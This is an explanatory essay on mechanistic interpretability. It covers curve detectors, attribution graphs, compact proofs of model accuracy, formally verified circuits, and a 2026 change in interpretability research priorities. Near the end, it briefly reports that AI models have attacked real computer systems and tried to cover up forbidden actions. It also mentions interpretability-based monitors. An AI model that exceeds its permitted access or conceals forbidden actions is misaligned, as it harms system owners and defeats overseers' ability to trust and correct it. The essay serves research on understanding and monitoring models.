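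Researchers first identified curve detectors through feature visualisations. The images optimised for some units in the image network InceptionV1 were full of curves, all bending the same way. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves, rotated them step by step and plotted each unit's response against the angle. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve. Unlike a feature visualisation, it also shows weak and middling responses. Each unit responded most at its own orientation and less as the curve turned away from it.

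The team then worked out from the weights how earlier units, many of them sensitive to lines, combine to detect a curve. In 2021 they used that account to write weights for a replacement circuit by hand, and its units behaved much like the learned ones. The test was demanding because someone who had misunderstood the mechanism would probably have written weights that didn't work. But it was slow and covered only one family of units in one network.

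Many other units looked less promising. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few units stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Many researchers therefore stopped studying units directly and trained a second model to separate a network's activity into a larger set of more specific *features*.

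### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used such features to draw the steps between a prompt and a language model's next word. Besides its attention layers, a Transformer has MLP layers, whose ordinary units process each position separately. The team trained a set of features to imitate the output of the MLP layers, with only a small fraction active at a time. They used up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

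Replacing the MLP layers with the features gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the best version agreed with the original on the most likely next word for 50% of test prompts. The team tested only words that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence, so that easy cases wouldn't inflate the figure.

A replacement model that matches the original's output half the time is too unreliable to explain a particular answer. So for each prompt, the researchers fix the attention weights at the values the original model computed and add an error term for the difference between each layer's true output and what the features produce. If a layer's true output is 10 and the features produce 7, the error term is 3. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. This agreement is not evidence that the features are right, because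 features that produced only 2 would get an error term of 8 and the total would still be 10.

The *attribution graph* is a drawing of the corrected model. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. An arrow from one feature to another has the strength

activation of the first feature × weight between the two

and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. One graph traces how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the right initial, and these feed others that promote "DAG" as a whole.

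Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of arrows, so a program prunes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error terms or deleted nodes. For another acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes with a completeness score of 0.87, the standard setting left 55 with 0.70, and heavy pruning left 27 with 0.58.

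Most readers see even simpler diagrams, which researchers make by grouping similar features by hand, labelling each group and drawing a few of the groups. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

### Checking a graph by changing the model

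Ameisen and colleagues use the graph to form hypotheses, which they test on the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one set of paths for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. If the graph is right, disturbing the features for "ends in 6" should make the final digit wrong but leave the size roughly correct.

They reversed the sign of those features, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the graph predicts, so the experiment supports the separation into two kinds of path. The model doesn't seem to have simply used the remaining digit twice. That would explain the 98, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but disturbing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, and the model answered 91.

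Across many features, the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of switching features off. This is good evidence that the arrows carry information about the original model. The team also compared the whole pattern of changes that a disturbance caused in the corrected replacement model and in the original. The patterns agreed fairly well one layer after the disturbance, but less and less in later layers.

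The checks on individual graphs are looser than the beak test. The team usually disturbed a whole group of features at once, checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and tried several ranges of layers before reporting the one with the largest effect. Predicting the size of the effect at a layer chosen in advance would have been a stricter test. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs imply much finer predictions than they tested.

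### What the drawn graph leaves out

The most serious omission is the reason for the attention weights. The method holds them fixed, so a graph can trace information from one position to another but can't explain why the model moved it. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show the comparison with "Aunt", which is the essential step in an induction head. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this may be a step backwards from the earlier work.

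The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features active on option B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The interventions don't show this either, because they also hold the attention weights fixed.

A graph also shows only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognising a familiar name suppresses features for being unable to answer. To find these features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Some graphs also consist largely of error terms. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask for malware and the model refused, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

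The labels can also be wrong. When the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found mistakes in labels they had chosen by reading example texts. For instance, they had labelled a feature "the answer ends in 5" when it was actually for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Arithmetic is unusually easy to check this way, and no comparable list of cases exists for a feature labelled "harmful request".

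Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the software's release, described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the model's steps. Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version and has since published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

### Proofs about a small model

An intervention tests a model only on the inputs that someone tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model could help prove something about its behavior on all inputs. They trained 151 small Transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of sequences.

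There are only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, so a computer can run a model on all of them. Doing so proves the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the proof is very long. At the other extreme, a one-line proof establishes that the accuracy is at least zero. Gross and colleagues wanted a short proof of a useful lower bound.

They found that the head gives larger numbers more weight and then copies the numbers according to their weights. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. A simplified calculation shows why this factor is large enough for the sequence 20, 19, 19, 19. If each 19 has a weight of 1, the 20 has a weight of 3.4, slightly more than the 19s' combined weight of 3. The model therefore answers 20, provided the head copies every number equally strongly. With a factor of 2.5, it would have answered 19.

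Knowing the model's structure reduces the number of cases a proof has to check. For example, a proof can cover the sequence 20, 7, 12, 3 by checking simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 20, 7, 7, 3 and 20, 12, 12, 3. Gross and colleagues prove that if a model of this design gets all the simpler sequences right, it also gets the sequence that mixes them right. Shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations taken from the explanation, and assume the worst case for everything the approximations miss.

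| Kind of proof | Arithmetic operations (approx.) | Accuracy guaranteed (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention weights | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but the proofs guarantee different levels of accuracy. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is another 16 times shorter, and its guarantee is 25 points lower still.

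Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Proofs of similar length tended to give tighter guarantees for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. A proof could therefore be used to grade an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging the accuracy and simplicity of explanations obtained in other ways.

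The last row of the table is a reason for caution about such grades, because a poor guarantee can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the calculation treated worst cases too crudely. Suppose two parts of a model contribute 0 and 10 on one input, and 10 and 0 on another. The total is always 10, but adding the worst case of each part gives 0. A more careful calculation recovers most of the loss, and in the experiment it doubled the guarantee without making the proof much longer.

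This problem gets worse as more parts interact. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination of them was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors fail to build up in practice. They leave to later work the possible alternative of arguing about typical errors instead of the worst ones, which would no longer give a strict proof.

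### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers often summarise a mechanism by drawing a *circuit*, a small part of a network that is supposed to produce some behaviour by itself. The usual test is to fix everything outside the circuit at a constant, such as zero, and check on a sample of inputs that the output stays about the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sample with a guarantee:

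|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of the chosen images

where the vertical bars stand for the distance between the two outputs. To check this, they join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input and give it to a verification program. Such programs search for an input that breaks a stated rule, or prove that there is none. The condition fixes what a reader may conclude from the drawing, much as system E does for Euclid's figures.

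They tested this on image networks for handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and the aircraft-taxiing dataset TaxiNet. The networks and the values of ε came from earlier verification studies, particularly the benchmarks of an annual competition for verification programs. The circuits were small, with average sizes from about 5 to 66 neurons or filters.

Circuits found by sampling often failed the stricter test. The required agreement held throughout the neighbourhood for 46.5% of them on the small photographs, 27.6% on traffic signs, 19.2% on digits and 9.5% on TaxiNet. It held for every circuit found by the new method, which guarantees it, and these circuits were on average at most about three components larger. The new method took about 50 minutes to find a circuit for the small photographs, while sampling took a quarter of a second.

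Hadad and colleagues also varied the constants outside the circuit, since a circuit that works when the rest of the network is set to zero may fail when the rest takes the values it would have on another image. In the small photographs, only 46.4% of circuits found with zeros and 33.3% of those found with average values still worked under all such changes within the range considered. Certifying a circuit against these changes took about 90 minutes.

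A guaranteed circuit may not be the only one. In one of their toy examples, a network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It adds the outputs of several components (mod 2), and the total always equals x₂. One component outputs x₂, so it is a complete circuit on its own. Another outputs x₁ and a third outputs x₁ + x₂. Together these two also form a complete circuit, because the x₁'s cancel, and neither can be removed without making the circuit's output wrong. Someone who saw a drawing of only the second circuit might conclude that the network depends on x₁, although x₁ never affects its output.

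Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The guarantee from Hadad and colleagues is behavioural. It rules out a circuit that agrees with the model only on the sampled images, but it doesn't establish how the rest of the network contributes when it isn't held constant.

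### Small models and narrow ranges

The obvious objection to both kinds of proof is that they don't cover the models people worry about. Gross and colleagues covered every input, but for a one-layer model with a vocabulary of 64 numbers. A language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, which can form about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four. Even a proof in which the number of cases was only the cube of the vocabulary size would have over 10¹⁴ cases for texts of that length. Hadad and colleagues handled deeper networks by restricting the inputs to small changes around particular images, so their guarantee for one photograph of a stop sign may not extend to another taken from a different angle.

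Hadad and colleagues answer that verification programs are improving quickly and that their method will improve with them. That may be so for image classifiers, but faster programs won't be enough for larger models, because a proof also needs an exact statement of what the model should do. "Output the largest number" is exact, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmless or honest reply.

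### The change of priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey, one of the main contributors to the work on attribution graphs, announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

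Part of the reason is that a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to explain completely. Lindsey also points to more urgent needs. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the reasoning they do write may reveal less than it used to.

One method now in favour produces sentences instead of diagrams. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. A sentence such as "the model believes this is a test" is a more definite claim than a bright patch. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't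 directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent sentence could still be wrong. The team therefore checked its main findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools, though they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues that researchers abandoned individual units too early. His preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counts a neuron's positive and negative responses as separate cases. He estimates that about 90% of the cases examined have one main job and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained, though he warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), adds a stricter test by using a neuron's written description to predict when it will fire. Even if most descriptions pass, knowing what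 each neuron does would not be enough to explain how they produce an answer together.

In his essay, Cammarata also revisits a drawing that he and Chris Olah helped make famous. It showed a car unit feeding into several dog units, which they took as a sign that the network was storing "car" among the dog units for later layers to recover. Their interpretation implied that some later unit would read the combination back out, but Cammarata now reports that none does.
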